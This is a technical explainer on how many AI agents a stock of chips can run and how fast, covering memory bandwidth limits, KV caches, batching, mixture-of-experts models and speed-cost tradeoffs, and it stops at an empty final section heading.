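# How many AI research agents a stock of chips can run, and how fast: memory bandwidth, speed and parallelism

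## How a language model writes text and what the chips must do

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that opens files, runs commands and feeds the results back to the model, so that it can carry out tasks that take many steps. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference requires specialised AI chips, and any company has a limited number of them. It can use them to run many agents slowly or far fewer agents quickly.

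The same chips can run many slow agents or far fewer fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates this tradeoff for a very large hypothetical model on 1,000 hypothetical chips from 2027. If the chips run as many agents as their memory can hold, they serve 440,000, each writing 45 tokens a second. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) If the chips are arranged for speed, they serve only 1,000 agents, but each writes 1,350 tokens a second, provided the links between the chips are fast enough.

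*Why we need more compute for inference* estimates that a person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 6 tokens a second. Even the slow agents therefore write several times faster than people read. Reading speed used to be the standard, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* notes that 10 tokens a second was considered fast enough a few years ago. That made sense when a person was waiting to read each answer. But an agent uses much of what it writes in its own next step, so there is no obvious speed beyond which going faster would be useless.

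Forecasts of AI research depend heavily on which arrangement the forecaster picks. The crowded arrangement should get more done if research splits into hundreds of thousands of independent pieces. But if each result has to wait for the one before it, its agents take a month to finish a chain of reasoning that the fast agents finish in a day (own arithmetic from Dean's speeds). Dean chooses an arrangement in between and calls the choice naive speculation.

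### Tokens and weights

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. To produce a token, the chips turn the text so far into numbers and combine these with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer. This gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, has one trillion weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, puts their size at 500 gigabytes (GB) at four bits per weight in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Each token needs only a few per cent of the weights, which saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips must hold them all because the next token may need a different few per cent. Epoch AI says it knows little about how the closed frontier models differ from Kimi, so the numbers below are only a guide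 to the scale of those models.

### One agent, one step

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent works. Software assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out any action specified in the model's answer, and repeats these steps until the model writes a closing message to the user. Suppose such an agent has to find out why a script crashes. The token counts below are invented, but their totals match the 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens that Epoch AI uses for a general request.

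The agent's software has just opened the script. It places the script's 6,000 tokens after 2,000 tokens of instructions and sends everything to the model. The chips can process many of these 8,000 tokens at once because all of them are available from the start. This stage is called prefill. It produces the KV cache, a stored record of the tokens so far, which the model uses to take them into account when it processes later tokens. K and V stand for "keys" and "values", two sets of numbers for each token in each layer. Without the cache, the chips would have to process the entire text again for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes at this length, or about 35 kilobytes per token (own arithmetic).

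Then the agent "thinks", meaning that before it acts, the model writes, say, 900 tokens of reasoning about what might have gone wrong. This stage is called decode. The chips cannot process these tokens in parallel, as they do in prefill, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that token N+1 cannot begin until token N exists. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights and the agent's KV cache again.

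Writing takes far longer than prefill. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running at their rated speeds would take about one millisecond to prefill 8,000 tokens and about 870 milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for a single agent. Nearly all of the writing time is spent moving weights out of memory. Real systems are much slower. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, it found that they reached about 30% of the rated memory speed and lost another 5 milliseconds on each token. At those rates, writing the 1,000 tokens would take nearly 8 seconds (own arithmetic).

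The last 100 of the thousand tokens are a tool call, which is a command to run the script's tests, written in an agreed format. The chips generate these tokens in the same way as any others. The agent's software recognises the format and runs the tests, usually on an ordinary processor. Meanwhile, the AI chips work on other agents, but this agent's KV cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves or deletes it.

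The tests return 500 tokens of error messages. The software adds these to the end of everything that came before and sends it all to the model as a new prompt. OpenAI describes conversations the same way, with earlier messages and tool calls included in the prompt for each new message. In this example, the new prompt is 9,500 tokens long, and the chips have already processed the first 9,000. If the cache is still there, prefill covers only the 500 new tokens; otherwise it must process all 9,500.

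Whether the cache is still there depends on fairly ordinary engineering details. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs a benchmark that reproduces the structure of recorded coding sessions, including pauses and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of its task). SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that cache reuse falls sharply if successive turns of one conversation land on different machines. Losing the cache matters more later in a session, when the cache is larger. Epoch AI also models agent requests with 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. At 128,000 tokens, one agent's cache on Kimi K2.6 would fill about 4.5 GB (own arithmetic).

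### Four limits of a chip system

Sankaralingam's *Serving Intelligence*, a talk on work at Nvidia, lists four hardware properties that determine how fast a language model writes text: compute, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delays when chips synchronise. The table gives figures for two Nvidia chips, the GB300 and its successor Rubin, which is now in full production. The GB300 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia.

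| Limit | What it measures | GB300, per chip | Rubin, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | arithmetic operations a second (4-bit numbers) | 15,000 trillion | 35,000 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | bytes moved between memory and arithmetic units in a second | 8 terabytes (TB) | 19.2 TB |
| Memory capacity | bytes the chip's fast memory can hold | 278 GB usable | 288 GB nominal |
| Links | bytes exchanged with other chips in the rack in a second | 0.9 TB each way | 3 TB, probably both ways added together |

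A chip's FLOP/s figure depends on how precise the numbers are. A GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 2,500 trillion with 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion for Rubin, but unlike the 35,000 trillion in the table, that figure applies only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic.

The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which manufacturers stack and place right beside the processor. A GB300 can read eight terabytes a second from it, so reading the full memory once takes about a twenty-ninth of a second (own arithmetic). If the weights and caches fill the memory and the chip has to read all of them for each round of tokens, no agent on that chip can get more than about 29 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

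Memory capacity determines which models fit on a chip. Kimi K2.6 takes 500 GB, which is more than one GB300 can hold, so it needs at least two, even before any KV caches are stored. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, the study behind Sankaralingam's talk, find that serving one large model takes hundreds of gigabytes. Agents add to that. In Sankaralingam's figures for Meta's Llama 3 405B, the memory needed grows from 375 GB for one user with a text of 4,000 tokens to 1,382 GB for 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. Capacity is also the only limit in the table that hardly changes from GB300 to Rubin, while FLOP/s and bandwidth both more than double.

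The links between chips matter as soon as a model occupies more than one chip. If the chips share the work on each layer, they have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A GB300 exchanges data with its neighbours about nine times more slowly than it reads its own memory. Beyond the rack, NVIDIA gives each chip 800 gigabits a second, or 0.1 TB a second, which is another nine times slower (own arithmetic). The delay before an exchange completes can slow the model even when there is little data to send. Davies and colleagues put the tolerable delay at around one microsecond, above which high memory bandwidth is wasted. If a model needs 200 such exchanges for each token, they take 0.2 milliseconds in total at one microsecond each, and 2 milliseconds at ten microseconds each. The 2 milliseconds alone would hold every agent below 500 tokens a second (own arithmetic).

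Because there are four limits, no single number describes a stock of chips. Forecasters often count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would provide the same computing power. But the count depends on which capability is compared. One of Dean's imagined chips is worth 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory bandwidth, and he uses the bandwidth count to work out how many agents it can serve. For real chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

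Dean's chip is comparable to a GB300 rack of 72 chips. It has 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second, while the rack has 20 TB and 576 TB a second. His 1,000 chips are therefore roughly equivalent to 1,000 of today's racks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025.

### Copies, serial speed and throughput

Reading half a terabyte of weights to write one token for one agent would be wasteful, so operators serve many agents with each read. A model instance is one loaded set of weights, on one or more chips, that serves a group of agents together, and the batch size is the number of agents in that group. Each agent being served counts as a copy, even though they all share the same weights, so an instance with a batch size of 100 runs 100 copies.

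Suppose that this instance needs 20 milliseconds for one step of decode. In each step it writes one token for every copy in the batch, 100 tokens in all, and it gets through 50 steps a second. Each copy therefore receives 50 tokens a second, which is its serial speed. The instance as a whole writes 5,000 tokens a second, which is its throughput. Ten such instances run 1,000 copies and write 50,000 tokens a second. In general:

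throughput = copies × serial speed

Now suppose the operator cuts the batch to 10 and the step shrinks to 8 milliseconds. Serial speed rises to 125 tokens a second, and the throughput of the instance drops to 1,250 tokens a second. (Both step times are invented; how far the step really shrinks depends on the chips and the model.) Dean's two arrangements follow the same pattern on a larger scale. His 440,000 slow copies write 19.8 million tokens a second in total. His 1,000 fast copies each run thirty times as fast but write only 1.35 million in total, a drop of more than nine-tenths (own arithmetic).

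Published speeds are not always comparable. SemiAnalysis uses "interactivity" to mean serial speed during decode alone, but it also reports a version that includes the wait for the first token, most of which is prefill and queueing. The difference can be large for agents, since many of their answers are short. At 100 tokens a second, a tool call of 50 tokens takes half a second to write. If the agent also waits two seconds for the first token, its effective speed is 20 tokens a second (own arithmetic). An agent receives no tokens while it waits for its tests to finish, so a company can have more agents at work than its chips are serving at any given moment.

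### Longer thinking or more agents

Inference-time compute is the computing power used to run a model on a task, rather than to train it. More of it often improves the answers, because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts, but it also takes up more chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, points out that if a new model needs more computing power per copy to perform well, its developer can run fewer copies at once.

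A company can use the same number of tokens on one agent that thinks for a long time or on many that think briefly. At a serial speed of 100 tokens a second, one agent needs 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, to write a million tokens. A hundred agents working in parallel at that speed, each writing 10,000 tokens, finish in 100 seconds. With one long train of thought, the chips also have to read more memory per token. On Kimi K2.6, the single agent's KV cache would grow to about 35 GB, all of which the chips must read for each further token, while the cache of each of the hundred agents would never exceed about 0.35 GB (own arithmetic throughout).

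The hundred short attempts still can't replace the long one if the problem takes a million tokens of reasoning in which each part builds on the last. In that case, only a higher serial speed would shorten the three hours, and adding another ninety-nine agents would not help.

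## Why writing tokens is limited by memory bandwidth

How fast a single agent can write depends on how long the chips take over one step of decode. During a step, a chip does two jobs at once. It moves weights and KV caches from memory to its arithmetic units, and it multiplies and adds the numbers that have already arrived. Because the jobs overlap, the step takes at least as long as the slower one:

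step time ≥ the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ FLOP/s)

Nvidia's B200, the chip before the GB300, has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB a second. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 64 TB a second for a machine with eight of these chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the same bandwidth per chip, along with 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. If one B200 holds a model with 100 billion weights at four bits each, or 50 GB in all, and writes for one agent with a short text, then for each token, reading the weights takes 6.25 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.02 milliseconds. The agent gets at most 160 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time (own arithmetic).

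### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. In the example it is 4, because each weight takes up half a byte and needs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The B200 can do 1,125 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (9,000 trillion operations per second divided by 8 trillion bytes per second). A program with an intensity below 1,125 is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data, and one above it is compute-bound, meaning that the memory is idle while the arithmetic units catch up.

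Engineers show this with the roofline model, a graph that plots attainable operations per second against intensity. The line rises with intensity because the chip does more operations on each byte it moves, and it goes flat where the chip reaches its top arithmetic speed. Computer scientists at Berkeley introduced the model in 2009 to show programmers what limited the speed of their code on four processors of the time. The line went flat at between a third of an operation and seven operations per byte, depending on the processor.

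### How many copies can share one reading

Once a weight has reached the arithmetic units, the chip can use it for every copy in the batch. A batch of 10 therefore has an intensity of 40 on the B200, and a batch of 100 has an intensity of 400. The two times are equal at about 280 copies. Epoch AI gives the general formula for this critical batch size:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

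Below the critical size, adding copies barely slows each step as long as their texts are short. With 280 copies, the 100-billion-weight model still takes 6.25 milliseconds per step, so each copy writes 160 tokens a second and total throughput rises from 160 to about 45,000 tokens a second. With 560 copies, the arithmetic takes 12.5 milliseconds, so each copy slows to 80 tokens a second and total throughput stays at about 45,000 (own arithmetic).

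The critical batch is similar on quite different chips. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives 240 for Google's TPU v5e, a much smaller chip that does 197 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 0.82 TB a second from memory. If the weights are stored in 8 bits but the chip still calculates in 16, each weight takes half as long to read and the same time to multiply, so the critical batch falls to 120. If the arithmetic also moves to 8 bits, it runs twice as fast and the critical batch returns to 240.

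All this assumes a dense model, one that uses every weight for every token. Many large models, including Kimi K2.6, are mixture-of-experts models. Much of each layer in these models consists of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different copies use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. The chip then reads nearly the whole model but does only a small part of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need.

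The critical batch size rises in proportion to the ratio of total to active weights. In an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, puts the batch needed at about 300 times this ratio. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek-V3, which gives 2,400 copies. But he also says that the model uses 37 billion of its 700 billion weights for each token, which makes the ratio about 19. The critical batch on a B200 would then be about 5,300 (own arithmetic). Pope adds that operators usually use two or three times the calculated batch, since real systems fall short of their rated speeds.

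Small batches don't get the full benefit of sharing either. If each token uses one expert in s, and the choices are random, Epoch AI's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b copies needs is:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Suppose a model uses one expert in 32 for each token. A single copy needs about 3% of the experts, and 32 copies together need 64%. The chip writes 32 times as many tokens but reads about 20 times as many expert weights, so the reading per token falls by only a third. With 320 copies, the chip reads almost every expert, and the reading per token falls to a tenth of what a single copy needs (own arithmetic). An operator who runs such a model for a few fast agents gives up most of this saving.

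### Every copy brings its own cache

Batching does not reduce the amount of KV cache that has to be read for each user. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, users can share the weights, but each has a separate cache.

The chip reads the cache for attention, the part of each layer that relates the new token to the earlier ones. Attention runs in many parallel "heads". In the original design, every head has its own keys and values, and the size of one copy's cache is:

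cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. For Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with 40 layers and 40 heads, the cache takes up 0.8 MB per token, or 6.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. The weights take up 26 GB, so the caches of four agents with texts of that length take up more memory than the weights.

At 16 bits, this kind of attention does about one operation for each byte of cache. If the batch doubles, the operations and the bytes both double, and the intensity stays at one. How To Scale Your Model therefore adds the cache to the step time as a separate term, for which only bandwidth counts:

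step time ≥ copies × cache ÷ bandwidth + the larger of (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (weight operations ÷ FLOP/s)

The textbook applies this to Llama 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips with 128 GB of memory in total. It then repeats the calculation for a hypothetical version of the model with a cache one-fifth the size.

| Copies | Step time, full cache | Tokens a second, all copies | Step time, cache one-fifth the size | Tokens a second, all copies |
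|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ms | 201 | 4.2 ms | 240 |
| 16 | 20.3 ms | 788 | 7.2 ms | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69.3 ms (does not fit) | 923 | 17.0 ms | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249 ms (does not fit) | 964 | 53.0 ms (does not fit) | 4,529 |

With the full cache, running 240 agents instead of 16 would make each one twelve times slower and raise throughput by only 22%. With the smaller cache, the same chips can serve 64 agents instead of 16, and each runs slightly faster.

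Long texts make the problem worse. Epoch AI gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights whose cache grows by about 360 KB per token. An agent with 100,000 tokens of text has a 36 GB cache. The weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits, so with more than seven such agents, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading weights. Epoch AI estimates that at $2 an hour for an H100, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and a larger batch does not lower this cost.

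Even an unlimited batch would leave the arithmetic units mostly idle. Batching can reduce each agent's share of the weight reading to almost nothing, but generating each token still requires reading 36 GB of cache, which takes an H100 about 11 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, about 680 billion operations including attention, takes about 0.7 milliseconds at 16 bits, so the chip would use about 6% of its arithmetic capacity (own arithmetic). A faster processor with the same memory would not speed up these agents.

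### When the memory is full

The caches also have to fit into memory, which can limit the batch size long before arithmetic does when agents have long texts. Eight B200s hold 1,440 GB. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB of that, leaving 940 GB for caches, enough for about 3,400 agents with 8,000 tokens each or about 210 with 128,000 tokens each. The critical batch size for a model this sparse is several thousand (own arithmetic).

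A full memory limits speed on the B200 much as it does on the GB300. Reading all of it once takes 22.5 milliseconds, so each agent can write at most 44 tokens a second (own arithmetic). Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a read time of about 20 milliseconds is typical of many generations of HBM. He sees little point in making steps longer than that, since the chips would have time to read the same weights and caches twice.

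When agents run fast, chips reach their bandwidth limit before they fill their memory. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so above about 41 tokens a second, more memory capacity would not improve its performance. At the extreme of one token per millisecond, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) calculate in *RPU* that a current 48 GB stack of HBM could supply only 2.7% of its contents for each token. An operator who wants such speeds has to spread a model over many chips and leave most of their memory empty, as Dean's fast arrangement of 1,000 agents on 1,000 chips presumably does.

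### Ways to read fewer bytes

Model developers can make the cache much smaller, mostly by changing the design of attention. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads but only 8 sets, so its cache is a quarter the size it would otherwise be. Mistral Large 2 shares each set among 12 heads. Without this sharing, the 36 GB cache in the example above would be 432 GB (own arithmetic).

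NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* reports that each doubling of the group roughly halved the time spent on attention during decode. With texts of 32,000 tokens, the gains shrank once more than 16 heads shared a set, because fixed overheads started to dominate, but at 128,000 tokens the gains continued. Prefill time hardly changed. With one byte per number, the intensity of attention is about twice the group size, however long the text is. A group of eight therefore gives 16 operations per byte, while a GB300 could do 625 at that precision (own arithmetic). Grouped-query attention thus greatly reduces the time attention takes during decode, but decode remains firmly memory-bound.

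Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, goes further. For each token, the model stores one compressed set of numbers and all the heads work from it. Sankaralingam's memory figures show the effect. Subtracting the weights from the total gives approximate cache sizes for one agent with 128,000 tokens (own arithmetic):

| Model | Weights | Cache of one agent | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
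| Llama 3 8B | 7 GB | 8 GB | grouped-query |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 GB | 20 GB | grouped-query |
| Llama 3 405B | 375 GB | 31 GB | grouped-query |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 647 GB | 4.3 GB | latent |

DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest model in the table but has the smallest cache. On Llama 3 8B, a single agent with a long text needs more memory than the model itself. The drawback of latent attention is extra arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V3, each head works with 512 numbers per token instead of 128, which quadruples the attention arithmetic.

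Both methods still read something for every earlier token. Sparse attention reads only a selection of those tokens. According to Pope, the cache term in some of DeepSeek's papers on the technique grows with the square root of the text length, so a text 100 times longer would need only 10 times the reading. Linear attention replaces the record of individual tokens with a running summary of fixed size. Since a summary loses detail, developers often combine linear layers with layers that keep a record of each token. NVIDIA gives its Nemotron 3 as an example of a hybrid in which only some layers keep a cache that grows with the text. If three layers in four kept a fixed-size summary, the cache for a very long text would shrink to about a quarter (own arithmetic for an invented model).

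It is unknown how far developers of closed frontier models have reduced the cache per token. Pope estimated its size from Google's prices. Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more above 200,000 tokens, and he assumed that reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at about that point. Assuming 100 billion active weights, he got a cache of just under 2 KB per token, compared with about 35 KB for Kimi K2.6. Pope considers the figure plausible if a little small. It is weak evidence, because it rests on a guessed model size and on prices that may have been set for commercial reasons. But if it is even roughly right, a stock of chips can serve many more long-running agents than figures from open models suggest.

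Lower precision shrinks both the weights and the cache. Epoch AI modelled Llama 3 70B on H100s with 16-bit and 4-bit weights, choosing a balance of speed and cost for each. Moving to 4 bits raised the serial speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second, cut the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.23 and reduced the number of chips from 13 to 4. The weights shrank by three-quarters, but speed rose by less than half, partly because the smaller model ran on fewer chips. The cache stayed at 16 bits. Storing it at 8 bits would halve its size, though Epoch AI warns that lossy compression of the cache can make a model perform worse.

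### Where arithmetic is the limit

Prefill is the clearest exception. When an agent sends 8,000 tokens at once, the chip can use each weight 8,000 times after reading it once. At 4 bits that is 32,000 operations per byte for a dense model and about 1,700 for one as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, both above the B200's 1,125. The exception is less certain when agents add short pieces of text to long ones, as they often do. A test result of 500 tokens gives the sparse model about 105 operations per byte (own arithmetic), so prefill stays memory-bound unless the chip processes those tokens together with other agents' tokens. NVIDIA notes that prefill behaves like decode when the new text is short and the cached text is long.

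Decode can also become compute-bound if the batch is large and the texts are short, but they may have to be shorter than most agents' texts. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a dense model with 30 billion weights on 16 TPU v5e chips, where each copy has 8,192 tokens of text. A step takes 2.5 milliseconds with 4 copies and 21 milliseconds with 256 copies, which is more than the critical batch size. With 256 copies, the work with the weights is compute-bound but takes only about 5 of the 21 milliseconds, and reading caches takes the other 16 (own arithmetic from the textbook's figures).

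Latent attention is the most important exception for agents, because it applies to long texts. The cache is small and every head uses the same stored numbers, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Epoch AI finds that models with latent attention often become compute-bound at only about 10,000 tokens of text. Its calculation is for H100s, but a GB300 has nearly the same ratio of 16-bit arithmetic to bandwidth, so newer chips probably haven't changed the result much. Even in Mistral Large 2, which has no latent attention, the arithmetic for attention overtakes the arithmetic for the weights at about 57,000 tokens (own arithmetic). Pope's lecture leaves out the arithmetic of attention on the grounds that it matters only at millions of tokens, which may hold for models with sparse attention but can't be right for all models.

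Bandwidth also matters less at very high serial speeds. The operator then spreads the weights over so many chips that reading them takes little time, and delays between chips take up a growing share of each step. For short texts, Epoch AI estimates that doubling memory bandwidth alone would shorten the time per token by at most 20%.

### What chips achieve in practice

Measurements show that memory runs below full speed during decode, which suggests that bandwidth is not the only limit. Adiletta and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on four H100s at a batch size of 32, with 16,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. During decode, the chips used 32% of their rated memory bandwidth. At that rate, they can have used no more than about 3% of their 8-bit arithmetic capacity (own calculation).

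Part of the explanation is that a chip reads a model's weights one block at a time, with a fixed delay to start the calculation for each block. Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 reaches its full bandwidth only when it works on more than about 1 GB at a time, and the blocks in a typical model are much smaller. Dividing a model among several chips or storing it at lower precision makes the blocks smaller still, which reduces the benefit of both measures.

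Power consumption is consistent with this. The H100s drew 90% of their rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips generally draw 45–60% of their rated power during decode, while AMD's MI300 and two specialised chips draw 75–100%. The two studies are not fully independent, because Wei and Brooks worked on both, and Adiletta and colleagues use their measurements to argue for a chip of their own design. But Epoch AI's benchmark fit for Kimi K2.5, a different kind of model running on newer chips, also gave about 30% of the rated memory speed.

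Actual bandwidth is a third of rated bandwidth, so a forecast based on datasheet figures may give about three times as many agents as the chips can serve at a given speed. Better software could narrow this gap and speed up decode considerably on chips that companies already own.

### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

Chip designers have increased arithmetic speed much more than memory bandwidth. To reach its top speed, the Intel Xeon in the 2009 roofline comparison had to do about 7 operations per byte of memory traffic, while a B200 has to do 1,125. Much of the difference comes from precision, because the Xeon's numbers were 8 bytes long and the B200's are half a byte. The operations needed per number rose about tenfold, from 55 to 560 (own calculation, comparing a general-purpose processor with an AI chip).

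The recent record is less even. The table uses the lowest precision at which each chip has fast arithmetic. The last column gives the critical batch size for a dense model with weights at that precision. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Chip | Operations a second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,000 trillion (8-bit) | 3.35 TB/s | 597 | 299 |
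| B200 | 9,000 trillion (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,125 | 281 |
| GB300 | 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,875 | 469 |
| Rubin | 35,000 trillion (4-bit) | 19.2 TB/s | 1,823 | 456 |

Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth had stayed reasonably stable up to the first Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200. The table's figures fit this from the H100 to the B200. Operations per byte nearly doubled, but each byte also held twice as many numbers, so the critical batch size barely changed. It then rose by two-thirds with the GB300 and has fallen only slightly with Rubin, though a preliminary NVIDIA specification lists a bandwidth of 22 TB a second for Rubin, which would lower it to about 400. Measured at the same 8-bit precision, arithmetic speed grew almost ninefold from the H100 to Rubin, while bandwidth grew about sixfold.

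Raising a chip's FLOP/s can make little difference to decode speed. NVIDIA lists 72,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for a machine with eight B200s and 108,000 trillion for one with eight B300s, which are close relatives of the GB300. Memory bandwidth, however, went from 64 TB a second to 62, according to NVIDIA's datasheet for the newer machine. A B300 can hold more agents because it has more memory, but it can't read their caches any faster.

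## How speed is traded against cost when serving one model

An operator can make a copy write faster by serving fewer copies with each model instance or by spreading the instance over more chips. Either way, the chips write fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (2026) gives measurements for one configuration. When every copy's speed rose about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens a second, each chip's throughput fell about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens a second to about 200.

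The speed-cost frontier is the curve showing the lowest attainable cost per token at each serial speed. An operator who is not yet on the frontier can gain speed without raising the cost per token by choosing a better set-up. Once the operator is on the frontier, any further gain in speed raises the cost per token.

### A smaller batch or more chips

A smaller batch increases speed only to a limited extent, because the chips must still read the weights in every step. It mainly saves the work each copy adds, which is reading its KV cache, sending its intermediate results between chips and, in a mixture-of-experts model, reading the experts that no other copy needs.

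Tensor parallelism uses more chips to read the weights faster. It cuts each table of weights into pieces and gives each chip one piece, so eight chips read the table in an eighth of the time. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, and with many chips a standard model needs four of these exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges for every token.

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Once there are more chips than experts in use per token, adding chips hardly increases the amount of data to send, so this needs much less communication than tensor parallelism. It needs fast links between all the chips. Solmaz, in an AI-assisted write-up of Reiner Pope's lecture, describes how DeepSeek's 256 experts fit on 64 chips of a 72-chip rack,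 four to a chip. If they were spread over two racks, half of the traffic would cross the much slower links between racks.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers. It doesn't make a copy faster, since a token must still pass through all the layers in turn and each chip reads its own layers by itself. It mainly helps when a model would otherwise not fit into memory, which is rarely a problem at high speeds. Data parallelism runs several complete instances of the model side by side, which serves more copies but doesn't make any of them faster.

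### Erdil's model of the frontier

Ege Erdil's 2025 model for Epoch AI calculates the frontier from the specifications of a chip and a language model. It divides the time for one step of decode into four parts:

- arithmetic
- memory reads, for both weights and caches
- network transfer, the bytes sent between chips divided by the bandwidth of the links
- fixed delays, the time it takes to start a calculation or an exchange, however small it is

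Reading and arithmetic overlap, as before, but Erdil assumes that network time overlaps with neither. Software could split each exchange into pieces and start calculating with the first piece while the others were still on their way, but every piece would then bring its own fixed delay. The step time is therefore:

step time = network transfer + fixed delays + the larger of (memory reads, arithmetic)

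For the H100, Erdil assumes that starting a calculation takes 4 microseconds and starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds. An exchange takes about 10 microseconds longer each time the number of eight-chip machines involved doubles. Erdil also assumes that the chips reach 75% of their rated memory bandwidth, which looks high compared with the roughly 30% that other researchers later measured.

A program then tries many combinations of numbers of chips, batch sizes and ways of splitting the model. For each combination, it calculates the serial speed and the cost per token, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour. The frontier consists of the set-ups that no other set-up beats on both speed and cost.

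### From the cheapest point to the fastest

Erdil also gives a simplified version that one can work through by hand. It ignores caches and network transfer, takes the chips at their full rated speeds and allows one microsecond for a signal to get from one chip to the next. At the critical batch size, the formula is:

step time = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

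The formula has a square root because the best way to split a weight matrix among chips is along both its dimensions, so the number of chips in each exchange is only about the square root of the total. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights (140 GB) and a batch of 303 copies (own arithmetic).

| H100s | Reading weights | Network delay | Tokens a second, per copy | Tokens a second, per chip | Cost per million tokens |
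|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | 7,050 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 | 5,850 | $0.09 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 | 4,140 | $0.13 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2,740 | $0.20 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 920 | $0.60 |

Extra speed costs little at first and much more later. Going from 2 chips to 8 more than triples the speed and raises the cost per token by only a fifth, while going from 16 to 26 raises the cost by half for 7% more speed. Each added chip saves less reading time than the one before it, and the delay keeps growing. At 26 chips the two effects cancel out, and speed peaks at 235 tokens a second on H100s under these assumptions. With 64 chips, the model runs slower than with 16, and each token costs more than four times as much.

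Without the delays, speed would have no such limit. An operator could use eight times as many chips to run each copy four times as fast, paying twice as much per token, and then do the same again. Epoch AI takes this point from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and concludes that the delays are crucial to why companies don't serve models much faster.

The table still understates the cost of the fastest point, putting it at less than three times that of the slowest. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and attributes it to the omission of network transfer time. With a batch of 100 and a model slightly wider than Llama 3 70B, transfer can add 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, this adds about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the whole step takes in the fastest row. A batch of 10 would cut the transfer time to about half a millisecond, but the chips would then produce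 only a tenth as many tokens in each step (own arithmetic). An operator near the fast end therefore has to both add chips and run fewer copies.

### Results for named models

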